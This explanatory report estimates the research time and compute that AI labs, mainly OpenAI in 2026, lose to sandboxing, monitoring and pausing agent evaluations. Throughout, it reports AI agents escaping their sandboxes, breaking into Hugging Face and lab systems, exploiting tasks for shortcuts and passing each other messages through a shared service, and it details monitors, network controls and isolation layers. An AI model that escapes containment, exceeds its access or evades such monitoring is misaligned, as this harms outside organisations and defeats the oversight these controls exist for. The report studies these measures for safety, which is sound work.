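# How much research speed AI labs give up to contain their evaluations

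## What evaluation containment is and which costs it can impose

Evaluation containment is the set of technical barriers that keep an AI model under test from affecting anything outside the test. AI labs need these barriers because they test models as agents. An agent acts in steps by running code, browsing or using other tools, so it can in principle reach whatever its computer can reach. Engineers have to build them, computers have to run them, and the barriers can delay experiments or change their results. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. The natural measure would be research velocity, meaning how many useful experiments a lab completes and how soon it can act on the results.

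### How an agent evaluation runs

ExploitGym is a test of hacking skill that OpenAI runs on its models. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent must produce a working attack on a specified vulnerability in a piece of software. To prove it succeeded, the agent must bring back a "flag", a piece of data that it should be able to get only by breaking in.

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness, meaning the software and instructions around the model, lets it act by passing its commands to a computer and returning the output. This repeats until the agent submits an answer or runs out of budget. The computer is a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine or container set aside for that one attempt. OpenAI's sandboxes could offer a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer, according to its technical report on a July 2026 security incident. The software under attack runs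 in a separate container. At the end, an automated grader checks the flag and records a pass or a fail.

A rollout is one complete attempt at one task, and labs run a great many of them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes ExploitGym experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents. Many of the reviewed transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Nobody reads that much text by eye, and any cost added to each rollout is multiplied by the number of rollouts.

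Reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and receives reward for success, uses nearly the same machinery as an evaluation: a task, a harness, a sandbox and a grader. An evaluation reports the score, whereas training uses it to adjust the model so that whatever earned reward becomes more likely next time. Before the July incident, a single OpenAI container service supplied the sandboxes for both. A new rule about sandboxes therefore affects both, and OpenAI wrote its monitoring rule to cover RL training as well as evaluations wherever a sufficiently capable model has tools. Including RL considerably affects how much research speed a lab gives up, because hacking tests are occasional, while RL is one of the main ways a lab improves its models and includes many tasks that have nothing to do with hacking.

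Models carry habits from training into evaluations, which would be a problem for a lab that kept strict rules for evaluations and loose ones for training. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model most responsible for the July incident and found that out-of-bounds probing of the environment became more frequent as training went on and sometimes earned agents reward.

### The layers of containment

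The innermost layer is isolated execution, which separates the agent's code from the machine underneath. Containers do this with little overhead but share the core of the host's operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and shares much less, but it is somewhat slower and less convenient. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted model code.

Network limits restrict which addresses the sandbox can contact. Isolation alone does not restrict this, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber evaluation in which the institute deliberately left internet access open. Every agent stayed inside its virtual machine, but in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

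Many tasks require software libraries or web pages, so labs run controlled services instead of cutting off agents' network access entirely. These include package mirrors, which are internal copies of public software libraries, and cached webs, which are stores of saved pages that agents can search offline. Each service trades some safety for usefulness, because it makes more experiments possible but adds another system that the sandbox can reach. OpenAI describes its controls before July as a balance between security and utility, based on its understanding of the threat at the time, with looser rules for some workloads (single training, evaluation or research jobs) than for others.

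Monitoring means watching what the agent does with its access. In the system OpenAI described in August 2026, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the agent's actions and reasoning. The system pages on-call staff if it detects a likely breach of a critical boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

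The last part of containment is the power to halt a run, which requires both a fast way to stop it and staff who are willing to lose it. On 27 June 2026, eleven days before the agents in the July incident reached the internet, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity that responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* was describing a system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

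Since the incident, OpenAI's stated principle has been that the layers should overlap and fail independently, so that a break in one does not open the rest. Because this redundancy is the purpose of the design, a lab cannot reduce the overhead by dropping whichever layer has caught nothing lately.

### Why labs switch the safeguards off

Models sold to the public come with protections, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. Labs remove many of these protections for capability tests. With the classifiers on, a hacking evaluation would largely measure the classifiers, but the lab needs to know what the model can do when it tries (its capability) to decide how strong the protections should be. AISI reasons the same way and had also allowed open internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it. Models still in development pose a further problem because, as OpenAI's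 *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes, they may not have finished their safety training.

A model's propensity, meaning what it tends to do, is distinct from its capability, and protections can change it substantially. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised systems outside the scope of an ExploitGym task. With the harness and instructions from OpenAI's commercial coding product, the rate could fall to less than one percent of the rate under the plain research set-up. The exact ratio is uncertain because the experiments were preliminary and used the same benchmark as the incident. It is still believable that the product set-up lowers the rate, which means that the test most informative about capability is also the one where containment depends almost entirely on the outer barriers.

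### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym on its model GPT-5.6 Sol and on a highly capable research model that it did not intend to release, both without the usual production safeguards. From 8 July agents escaped their isolation and reached the public internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents also compromised some of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) quotes its post as describing "tens of thousands of automated actions". OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert on 19 July, its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company went public the next day. It then let in three outside researchers, Hjalmar Wijk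 and Ajeya Cotra of the independent evaluator METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research. Over six days on the premises, they examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, to answer seven agreed questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs and the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the researchers say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted.

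In that review, outsiders checked a good part of what the agents did, but not how much time and effort the repairs took. To estimate that, the public has to rely on OpenAI's own statements.

### Four kinds of cost

Calendar time is the easiest loss to see. When a lab stops a set of runs, all the work that depends on them happens later. OpenAI stopped runs more than once in 2026, first in the days after the incident and then during longer training pauses.

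Daily friction is harder to count, because the experiment still goes ahead, only more slowly or with fewer tools. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI gave an agent in a training run a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. The sandbox had no internet access, so the agent could not fetch the files, which made the task impossible by accident. Someone has to notice such a task and either supply the files or discard it. OpenAI says that the scale of its training runs makes it difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended. The company has since rebuilt its sandboxes with stricter controls, and sealed sandboxes will produce more of these cases unless staff supply everything the tasks require.

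Third, containment can take up computing power and staff time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference being monitored (inference is running a model, as opposed to updating it). Staff have to respond to alarms at all hours. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a lab should also have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run.

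Containment can also reduce validity, which is how far a test result supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. An agent in a sealed environment may score lower than the same agent with access to the open web, and a lab that reads the low score as low capability makes a mistake that won't appear in any budget. But containment also restores some validity, because an agent in a poorly contained test can get too high a score by finding a way to pass without doing the work. In OpenAI's internal tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (about 22%) had never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. This group accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, when they were looking for such shortcuts.

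### One-off and recurring costs

After the incident, OpenAI began fully rebuilding the compromised computing cluster, along with a database and storage systems. The rebuild is a large, visible, one-time disruption. A slowdown that recurs with every later experiment doesn't make news, but it deserves more attention than it tends to get because the lost time accumulates. A two-week stop takes just under 4% out of a year. A permanent 4% slowdown of every experiment loses about as much time in the first year, and the same again in each following year.

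The distinction between friction and rebuilding is not firm. Friction may shrink as engineers build better tools for working offline, while rebuilding may recur with each stronger generation of models. Cotra told Axios for *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that a lab can harden its sandboxes, but within six months its agents will be much more capable and, if they have the same motives, will look for the holes. She concluded that securing the test environment cannot be the whole answer. This suggests counting rebuilding as closer to ongoing work than to a one-time project.

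### Containment and the protection of weights

Labs were already spending heavily on research security before containment became a concern, mostly to keep attackers from stealing model weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Researchers have to put the weights on research machines to train a model, which exposes them to attack, as OpenAI notes in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*. Containment instead guards against the model itself acting on systems outside the evaluation.

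Containment and protection against theft share some security measures. In 2024, OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* already described a policy of blocking outbound connections by default and permitting only listed ones. This policy hinders both a thief trying to steal model weights and an agent trying to reach the internet. Only the burden of measures a lab adds specifically for containment should be attributed to containment. Attributing the burden of all security measures to it would overstate what the lab gives up, perhaps by a lot.

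### Why no single figure gives the total

The 20% overhead for monitoring is a share of the computing used for monitored inference. If that inference made up half of a lab's total computing, the overhead would be 10% of the total; if it made up a tenth, the overhead would be 2%. OpenAI did not say how much of its computing goes to monitored inference, and it added that the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

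A slowdown can also have several causes. OpenAI said it slowed down in August because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. At that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. The company also wanted more evidence that its models were behaving as intended before it scaled up. Even its own managers might struggle to say how many of the lost days were due to containment alone.

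Weak containment imposes costs too. Failed barriers led to both the rebuild after July and the investigation, in which Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of free model access in six days. A fair estimate of the burden of containment would subtract the losses from incidents that better barriers prevent, but nobody can observe those incidents.

The length of a pause can overstate the delay it causes. Two weeks without RL training delays a lab by two weeks only if its staff and chips have no other useful work to do and the rest of the lab's work depends on the paused run.

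## Time lost when training and evaluation were paused

Press reports differ on how often OpenAI paused its research in 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called the pause that OpenAI disclosed in August the company's first in response to safety concerns, although OpenAI had written a month earlier about withdrawing a model from its own staff. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counted the September pause as the second in three months and dated the first to July. The counts differ because the stoppages overlapped and covered different kinds of work. Estimating the lost time requires knowing what stopped on each occasion and for how long, but OpenAI has published both start and end dates for only one stoppage.

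### Withdrawn access to a long-running model

The earliest pause involved a general-purpose OpenAI model that was designed to work on its own for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited group of staff monitored access to the model, and they saw unwanted behaviour that existing tests had missed, including attempts to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company then withdrew access while it repaired both the model and the safeguards.

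OpenAI turned the observed failures into new evaluations, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long rollouts, and built a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

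On 20 July OpenAI wrote that it had begun restoring access "several weeks" earlier. It did not say when it had withdrawn access, so outsiders can't tell how long the pause lasted. The company as a whole probably lost little time, because few people had access to the model before the pause. Those who did were not able to work at their old speed once the pause ended, because OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately conservative. It has been tuning them since to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

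### The July halt and the two-week RL pause

OpenAI's response to the July break-in at Hugging Face was much broader. The company stopped inference by frontier models in its research clusters for every run that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. This also affected training, because RL on tasks that involve code or tools requires rollouts, which are a form of inference. Training that needs no tools, such as pretraining, could in principle continue.

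The complete halt seems to have been short. OpenAI wrote that it restored a more limited and secure way of executing code "fairly quickly" and then went through the workloads one by one. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes first. OpenAI gave no dates.

On 7 August OpenAI introduced stricter security controls for Astra because it could not rule out that the model had Critical hacking ability and wanted to continue developing it safely. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company also paused internal activities that did not meet the stricter requirements. These measures slowed Astra's development but did not stop it.

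Eleven days later, on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in RL training. The pause covered its latest models "intended for deployment", and OpenAI used the time to harden its research environments, test them with simulated attacks and extend its monitoring. The announcement describes the pause as over, so it must have begun by about 4 August. It may have overlapped with the aftermath of the July halt, the Astra restrictions or both, so adding up these stoppages could count some days twice.

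Forlini reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause, along with other research and work on customer products. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had shifted resources towards safety, so at least some staff time and computing power went to other work.

The only dollar estimate in the press is for the computing OpenAI used to investigate the July hack, which experts told Fortune probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate leaves out the engineering work on the new environments and the value of the delayed research, which presumably make up most of the "great cost and delays" that OpenAI acknowledged.

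### The largest planned run

OpenAI's largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold on 18 August, after the others had restarted. The company was running smaller experiments to assess model behaviour, validate its safeguards and gather more evidence that the model acts as its developers intend (alignment).

OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether or when its largest training run began. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, but does not mention the largest run. The originally planned start date isn't public either, so even a launch announcement would not reveal how long the run was delayed.

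This delay may set research back more than any other stoppage, since a lab's largest run is likely to matter a lot for its next generation of models. But containment accounts for only part of the delay, because OpenAI might have held the run back until it had evidence of alignment even if its sandboxes had been perfect.

### Which work came back first

When OpenAI published its account on 18 August, "a significant number of workloads" were still paused until staff could move them to environments that met the new security standard. Any that had stopped straight after the July incident had been idle for about four weeks, and any that had stopped when OpenAI tightened the rules for Astra had been idle for eleven days. OpenAI did not say how many workloads were waiting or when the last one was moved.

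OpenAI migrated safety and alignment workloads first, so research meant to make models more capable waited longest. The average delay across all jobs would understate the delay to that research. However, OpenAI had made its largest run conditional on new evidence about safeguards and alignment, and workloads of the kind it migrated first produce such evidence. Migrating them last could have delayed the capability work even more.

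### The pause from 20 September to 1 October

On 20 September an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI considered the event less serious than earlier ones, but it paused training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its latest models. ChatGPT and OpenAI's API kept running.

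OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, which makes eleven days. Condon's account implies a shorter one, because it places the decision to halt a few hours after a company disclosure on Friday 25 September. Counted from then, the pause lasted only six days. Perhaps OpenAI stopped some jobs on the 20th and the rest on the 25th, but it has not explained the difference. (An early Reuters story, which KSL carried, gives 2 September as the date of the incident. This looks like a slip for the 20th.)

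That story, KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, also reports that internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October, along with RL training. So for a week or more, OpenAI's researchers could not use their strongest models in their own work, at least for tasks that require tools.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Reuters reported that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before training resumed. The length of the pause therefore depended largely on repairs to containment, so it is the clearest measure OpenAI has given of the calendar time lost to containment.

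The loss went beyond the eleven-day pause. OpenAI decided never to restart the affected training run, even though its reward system already penalised this kind of escape, and planned a new run with more measures to improve alignment. The computing used for the old run before 20 September was therefore partly wasted, though the staff had presumably learned something from it. The discarded work could have set research back more than the pause did if the run was two months old, but it hardly matters if the run was three days old. OpenAI has not published the run's age.

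### Converting days into progress

A lab loses more from a day of delay when the field is moving fast. One measure of that speed is the growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days.

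If the time horizon doubles steadily every 110 days, it grows by a factor of 2^(d/110) over d days. A lab that stops completely for 14 days and then resumes its old growth rate would give up about 9% of growth, since 2^(14/110) is about 1.09. An 11-day pause would give up about 7%. The two pauses together last 25 days and would give up about 17%, slightly more than the sum of 9% and 7% because growth compounds.

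Suppose a lab has lost 25 days to a pause and its best model has a time horizon of 20 hours. Without the pause, its best model would have a horizon of about 23.4 hours. The lab would still reach that level, but 25 days later.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, it noted that its original data had shown a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that slower rate, the same stoppages would have cost about half as much:

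| Length of a complete stop | Growth lost if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth lost if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 days (September pause, from the 25th) | 4% | 2% |
| 11 days (September pause, from the 20th) | 7% | 4% |
| 14 days (two-week RL pause) | 9% | 5% |
| 25 days (14 + 11) | 17% | 8% |

A single pause delays the growth curve without changing its slope. Repeated pauses flatten the curve, so in the long run their frequency matters more than the length of any one pause. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it expects to have to "hit pause" again. Losing 25 days every year would stretch a doubling time of 3.6 months to about 3.9 months. Losing 25 days every quarter would stretch it to about 5 months and cut a year's growth from roughly tenfold to roughly fivefold. Nothing published so far indicates that OpenAI will pause every quarter.

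### Why 17% may be too high or too low

The calculation assumes that a pause stops all work that improves models, but OpenAI's pauses did not. During the two-week RL pause, its researchers could still run smaller experiments and analyse old results, which also contribute to AI progress. If half of the company's progress depended on the paused work, 25 days of pause would amount to 12.5 days of delay, or about 8% of growth.

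Chips freed by a pause can also do other work, and OpenAI was short of chips at the time. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription. Since OpenAI was turning away paying customers, it is unlikely to have left many chips idle for two weeks if it could move them between research and products. The staff who hardened the environments during the pauses were also doing work that the company would have needed eventually.

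The estimate should also be adjusted upward because the 25 days leave out the July halt, the jobs that waited for migration, the delay to the largest run and the run that OpenAI abandoned. A long delay to a small part of the work can slow progress as much as a short delay to all of it. If, for illustration, a fifth of OpenAI's progress depended on jobs that stayed paused for another 60 days, that would add 12 days of delay and bring the halved estimate of 12.5 days back up to nearly 25.

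Withdrawing the models may also have slowed research, because labs now use AI to do AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of this at Anthropic, which concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. If the same holds at OpenAI, researchers who lost access to the strongest models in September worked more slowly on everything, including projects that the pause did not formally cover. The slowdown would have been smaller if staff could still use released models.

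All of these corrections change the number of days, and converting days into percentages adds no evidence about how much work OpenAI lost. A figure of 17% is correct if the effective delay was 25 days, but the published facts are also compatible with a delay of less than two weeks or more than a month, so the figure shouldn't be read as a measurement.

### What OpenAI's later results can tell us

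Outsiders could see little sign that OpenAI had lost much time. GPT-6 Astra was on the market by 11 September, about five weeks after OpenAI slowed its development. On 18 October, 17 days after training resumed, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof on 26 October (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). The same day, it released an AI-made refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in theoretical computer science. Lance Fortnow discusses the refutation in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

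The record can't show how much the pauses slowed OpenAI's research, even if the effect looks small, because it only includes what happened with the pauses. Without them, OpenAI might have had the same proofs in September, or a better model in November.

Results also lag behind training. A model that finds a proof in October may have gained most of its ability from training before August, in which case the October results are weak evidence of the pauses' effect. Any harm from the pauses should appear in models that OpenAI would otherwise have trained in August and September. The obvious example is the largest planned run, whose effects may not be visible for months.

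Measurements of capability are also too imprecise to reveal a delay of 25 days. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, whereas a 25-day delay amounts to a factor of 1.17. METR has since added harder tasks, but the interval would have to be far narrower for such a delay to be detectable.

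Comparing one lab with another doesn't work well as a substitute for an experiment either, because labs differ in computing power, methods and release plans, and keep the relevant data to themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access, yet Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Even with that access, METR estimated that the rate of progress had doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Losing 25 days in a year would lower the average rate by about 7%, which is too small to detect within such a range.

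### Delayed releases

Not every delayed release is caused by containment. On 28 September, during the second training pause, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar." It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

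The Associated Press reported that the release of GPT-6.1 was delayed, but the Otago Daily Times headline *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* implies that it was cancelled. Either way, Jain's explanation concerns how the model tends to behave, and a better sandbox would not have made it fit for release, so the lost time should be attributed to alignment. Astra's earlier slowdown, in August, more plausibly counts as time lost to containment, since OpenAI linked it to the security of the environments in which it developed the model. But OpenAI never published Astra's original planned release date, so the number of days lost is also unknown.

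### The pause at Anthropic

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported on 2 September that Anthropic had also paused training of unreleased models for "several weeks". The company did so because of two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by AISI.

The disclosure seems at odds with what Anthropic had been saying two weeks earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company maintained in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report, which called a pause on its most capable models unnecessary as long as its measures held. Anthropic may have been training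 some unreleased models and not others at that point, or its pause may already have ended, but one can't tell without dates.

If "several weeks" means three to six, time horizon would grow by 14% to 30% over that period at METR's rate, and a complete stop would lose that growth. Anthropic paused only some of its training, so the real loss should be lower, but how much lower is unknown. From April onwards, Anthropic also moved about 150 engineers from product teams to security work, so the immediate loss from that move was more to its products than to its research.

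Two rival labs paused in the same summer, so each lost less ground to the other than it would have by pausing alone. A lab that loses two weeks while its competitor loses three is behind its own schedule but has not lost ground to the competitor. When Nolan wrote, Anthropic was only the second leading lab to have revealed such a pause, and any lab that kept training through August gained ground on both.

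## How sealed sandboxes and restricted tools slow daily work

When OpenAI restarted its paused jobs, it moved many of them into an environment with stronger sandboxes and fewer connections. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident lists the controls in the old and new environments but doesn't measure how long work took under them. The effect on researchers' daily work must therefore mostly be inferred, except where engineers have measured the isolation software itself.

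### The research environment before and after July 2026

Before July, OpenAI's container service gave each run its own container and controlled its network access separately. Some workloads were meant to run without internet or tools, while others could use a limited browser, install packages from an internal mirror or reach web content through a centrally controlled cache. Many workloads shared one login for the mirror, which was convenient but made the mirror one large shared service.

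The new design starts from the assumption that any single workload, service or machine may be compromised, so OpenAI put further barriers behind each one:

| Part of the environment | Before July 2026 | After the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Where model code runs | A container for each run | A virtual-machine sandbox, if the code is high-risk or untrusted |
| Network rules | Set for each workload | A tightly controlled set of approved destinations, with separate controls at the sandbox and the cluster for high-risk or untrusted code |
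| Packages | A shared mirror with a shared login | No shared login for new workloads; supporting services isolated, restricted or replaced |
| Web content | A web cache for workloads that needed it | Cached content only for high-risk work; live fetching for other work, case by case |
| Access rights | More standing privileges | Fewer standing privileges |

Standing privileges are access rights that a person or program holds all the time, and not just for the length of a task.

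In October OpenAI tightened the web rule again. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that the company's most advanced models now browse and search a cached copy of the web throughout training. Any researchers who can still get live pages case by case are presumably working on something other than frontier training.

The burden also depends on which model a researcher uses. In August OpenAI required its strictest safeguards for work with Astra or its specialised hacking models, and for all other hacking-related work. A researcher testing a small model on arithmetic may hardly have noticed the change. Researchers therefore have a reason to develop an experiment on a weaker model and move it to the strict environment only at the end. This saves time unless the problem they are studying appears only in the stronger model.

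### Installing a library

Suppose a researcher wants the agents in an experiment to use a particular Python library. In the old environment, an agent ran an install command and the sandbox fetched the library from the mirror. If the library is already on an approved mirror, the new environment doesn't have to add any steps. Researchers may have had to change their set-up scripts once, when OpenAI removed the shared login, but a system can issue separate logins automatically.

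Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, found that, as of January, ChatGPT's sandbox blocked general internet requests from code but let the standard Python and JavaScript installers fetch packages through curated internal proxies. This suggests that a sandbox can be closed to the internet without slowing routine installations, although this product sandbox is separate from OpenAI's research clusters.

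A new or obscure library may be missing from the mirror. If the mirror fetches missing packages automatically, the researcher loses a few seconds. If a staff member has to approve each one, the researcher may lose an afternoon, and another if the library depends on a second one that is also missing.

Researchers can avoid much of this by installing everything in advance and starting every sandbox from the same prepared image. Preparing the image adds a step before the experiment, but if an installation takes 30 seconds and the experiment has 10,000 rollouts, it saves about 83 hours of sandbox time. The method works badly when the agent is also supposed to learn to choose and install the right tools, because the researcher has to guess which tools it might reasonably use.

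### Adding a data source

Data is likely to cause more trouble than software, because no standard catalogue lists everything an agent might need. In the old environment, a researcher could choose a configuration with access to the web cache and let the agent look for the data. In the new one, a researcher doing high-risk work has to make sure the cached service already has the data or supply it some other way. That probably means downloading the data outside the sandbox, checking it, storing a copy and connecting the copy to the experiment. Other researchers may ask for live fetching, which avoids the copying but requires them to wait for a decision.

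Access to a web service doesn't guarantee that an agent will find what it needs. In May, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs needed a protein database file that it could not reach. Another agent in the same experiment needed the same file and had access to a web cache, but its searches of public sources also failed. If a researcher had put the file in the sandbox at the start, neither agent would have had to search for it.

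Customers who use ChatGPT's offline search face a smaller version of the problem. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* recommends the feature for research on stable public pages and advises against it for work that needs real-time information or guaranteed access to a particular address. If the cache lacks a page, the user may have to upload the material by hand. This is a nuisance for one person missing one page, but for a researcher preparing thousands of tasks, finding the missing pages could become a separate project.

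A stored copy also saves some work. Live pages change or disappear, so two rollouts of the same task may get different information, and the researcher may not notice. With a fixed copy, every rollout gets the same material, and a colleague can repeat the experiment months later. Reusing the copy also spreads out the time spent making it. If preparing a dataset takes one working day and 50 experiments use it, that comes to about ten minutes per experiment.

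Some services, such as a booking site or a database that accepts changes, respond to what the agent does, so a static copy is not enough. Someone has to build a simulated version for the agent to practise on offline, and keep it working. Of all the ways to add a data source, this probably takes the most work. How closely the simulation must match the real service for results to be valid is a separate question.

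### Debugging a failed run

Extra layers are most likely to waste a researcher's time during debugging, because each one is another possible cause of failure. Suppose an agent tries to open a web page and gets no answer. In the old environment, the researcher would check the agent's command, the workload's network rules and the web service. Now the sandbox's own network controls, the cluster's independent controls or a gateway may have blocked the request, or the page may be missing from the cache, and all of these can look the same from inside the sandbox.

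Clear error messages would help with debugging, but an agent can learn about the barriers from messages that explain exactly which one blocked a request. It would be safer to give the agent a plain refusal and log the details where only staff can read them. OpenAI has been improving its collection of security logs, which could also shorten debugging if researchers are allowed to see the relevant entries.

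Reducing standing privileges adds another kind of delay, because a researcher who could once open a failed sandbox immediately may now have to request temporary access. The delay is trivial if the system grants access automatically within a minute, but if an administrator in another time zone has to approve it, the researcher may have forgotten the details of the problem by the time access arrives. Delays also matter more in debugging than in other work, because a researcher often tries one fix after another, perhaps ten in a day. Three extra minutes per attempt would add up to half an hour.

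But the old environment had failures too. Late on 4 July, heavy activity by agents made the shared package mirror unavailable. OpenAI took the compromised system offline the next day, brought a rebuilt one into service early on 6 July, and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. Any job that needed a package from that mirror in the meantime would have been stuck, even if it had nothing to do with hacking. Separate services take more work to maintain, but a failure in one stops fewer experiments.

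### Sharing a result

Sending a colleague a score should be about as easy as before, but transcripts, programs and other files that agents produce are harder to share. OpenAI extended its stronger isolation to software that could be compromised while processing model outputs, so a researcher may be unable to download an agent's files and open them with the usual tools on an ordinary research machine. The tools may have to run in a sandbox too, and only the finished table or chart would leave it.

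Network controls also affect sharing. OpenAI now monitors its approved connections for data theft and unusual traffic volumes. A researcher who moves several terabytes of transcripts to another cluster could look much like an attacker copying stolen data. The likely remedy is an approved route for large transfers, which researchers would have to learn but which would only need to be set up once.

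Agents also used the old environment's cross-team sharing for their own purposes, leaving messages for one another in the shared package service. OpenAI therefore can't easily keep a place where any workload can write and any other can read, however useful researchers find it. Researchers can still share results through a service that the agents' sandboxes can't reach, but they have to copy the results between the two.

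### What stronger isolation costs in computing

Besides the time people spend on extra steps, the sandbox technology itself uses machine time. Engineers outside the AI labs have measured this overhead, because cloud companies also need to run code they don't trust.

Ordinary containers are fast because their programs directly call the kernel, the core of the host's operating system. Google's gVisor intercepts those calls with a program that imitates much of the Linux kernel, so fewer of them reach the real one. Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud, runs a very small virtual machine (a microVM) with its own kernel. Kata Containers runs each group of containers inside a lightweight virtual machine, and developers can still use their container tools. Constantin reports that OpenAI's sandboxes are microVMs and that the company sent security fixes to Kata Containers and gVisor, among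 other projects. The fixes suggest that OpenAI uses or has at least tested both, but we can't tell from them which workloads run on which.

Start-up time is the smaller problem. Amazon reports that Firecracker starts running code in a microVM in about 125 milliseconds, uses less than 5 mebibytes of extra memory for each one, and can create up to 150 microVMs per second on one host. At that speed, starting 10,000 sandboxes takes about 21 minutes of machine time, spread over many machines. If each rollout lasts an hour, start-up adds less than 0.01% to the running time.

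Those figures leave out the time needed to copy files and load libraries, which may well take longer than starting the virtual machine. If a stronger sandbox adds ten seconds before the agent can begin, a one-hour rollout takes 0.3% longer and a one-minute rollout 17% longer. A lab that trains on many short coding exercises would therefore slow down much more than one running long hacking tests. The lab could keep a pool of sandboxes ready, but that takes memory, and it has to discard each sandbox after use to keep one rollout from affecting the next.

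Slower execution can matter more. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) compared gVisor with ordinary containers and found that simple requests to the kernel took at least 2.2 times as long, large downloads took 2.8 times as long, and opening a file could take 216 times as long. Google has changed gVisor considerably since then, so the exact ratios are out of date, but the pattern is still informative. A program that mostly calculates runs at nearly full speed, while one that constantly opens small files may slow down badly. Coding agents install packages and compile software all the time, and both tasks involve many small files.

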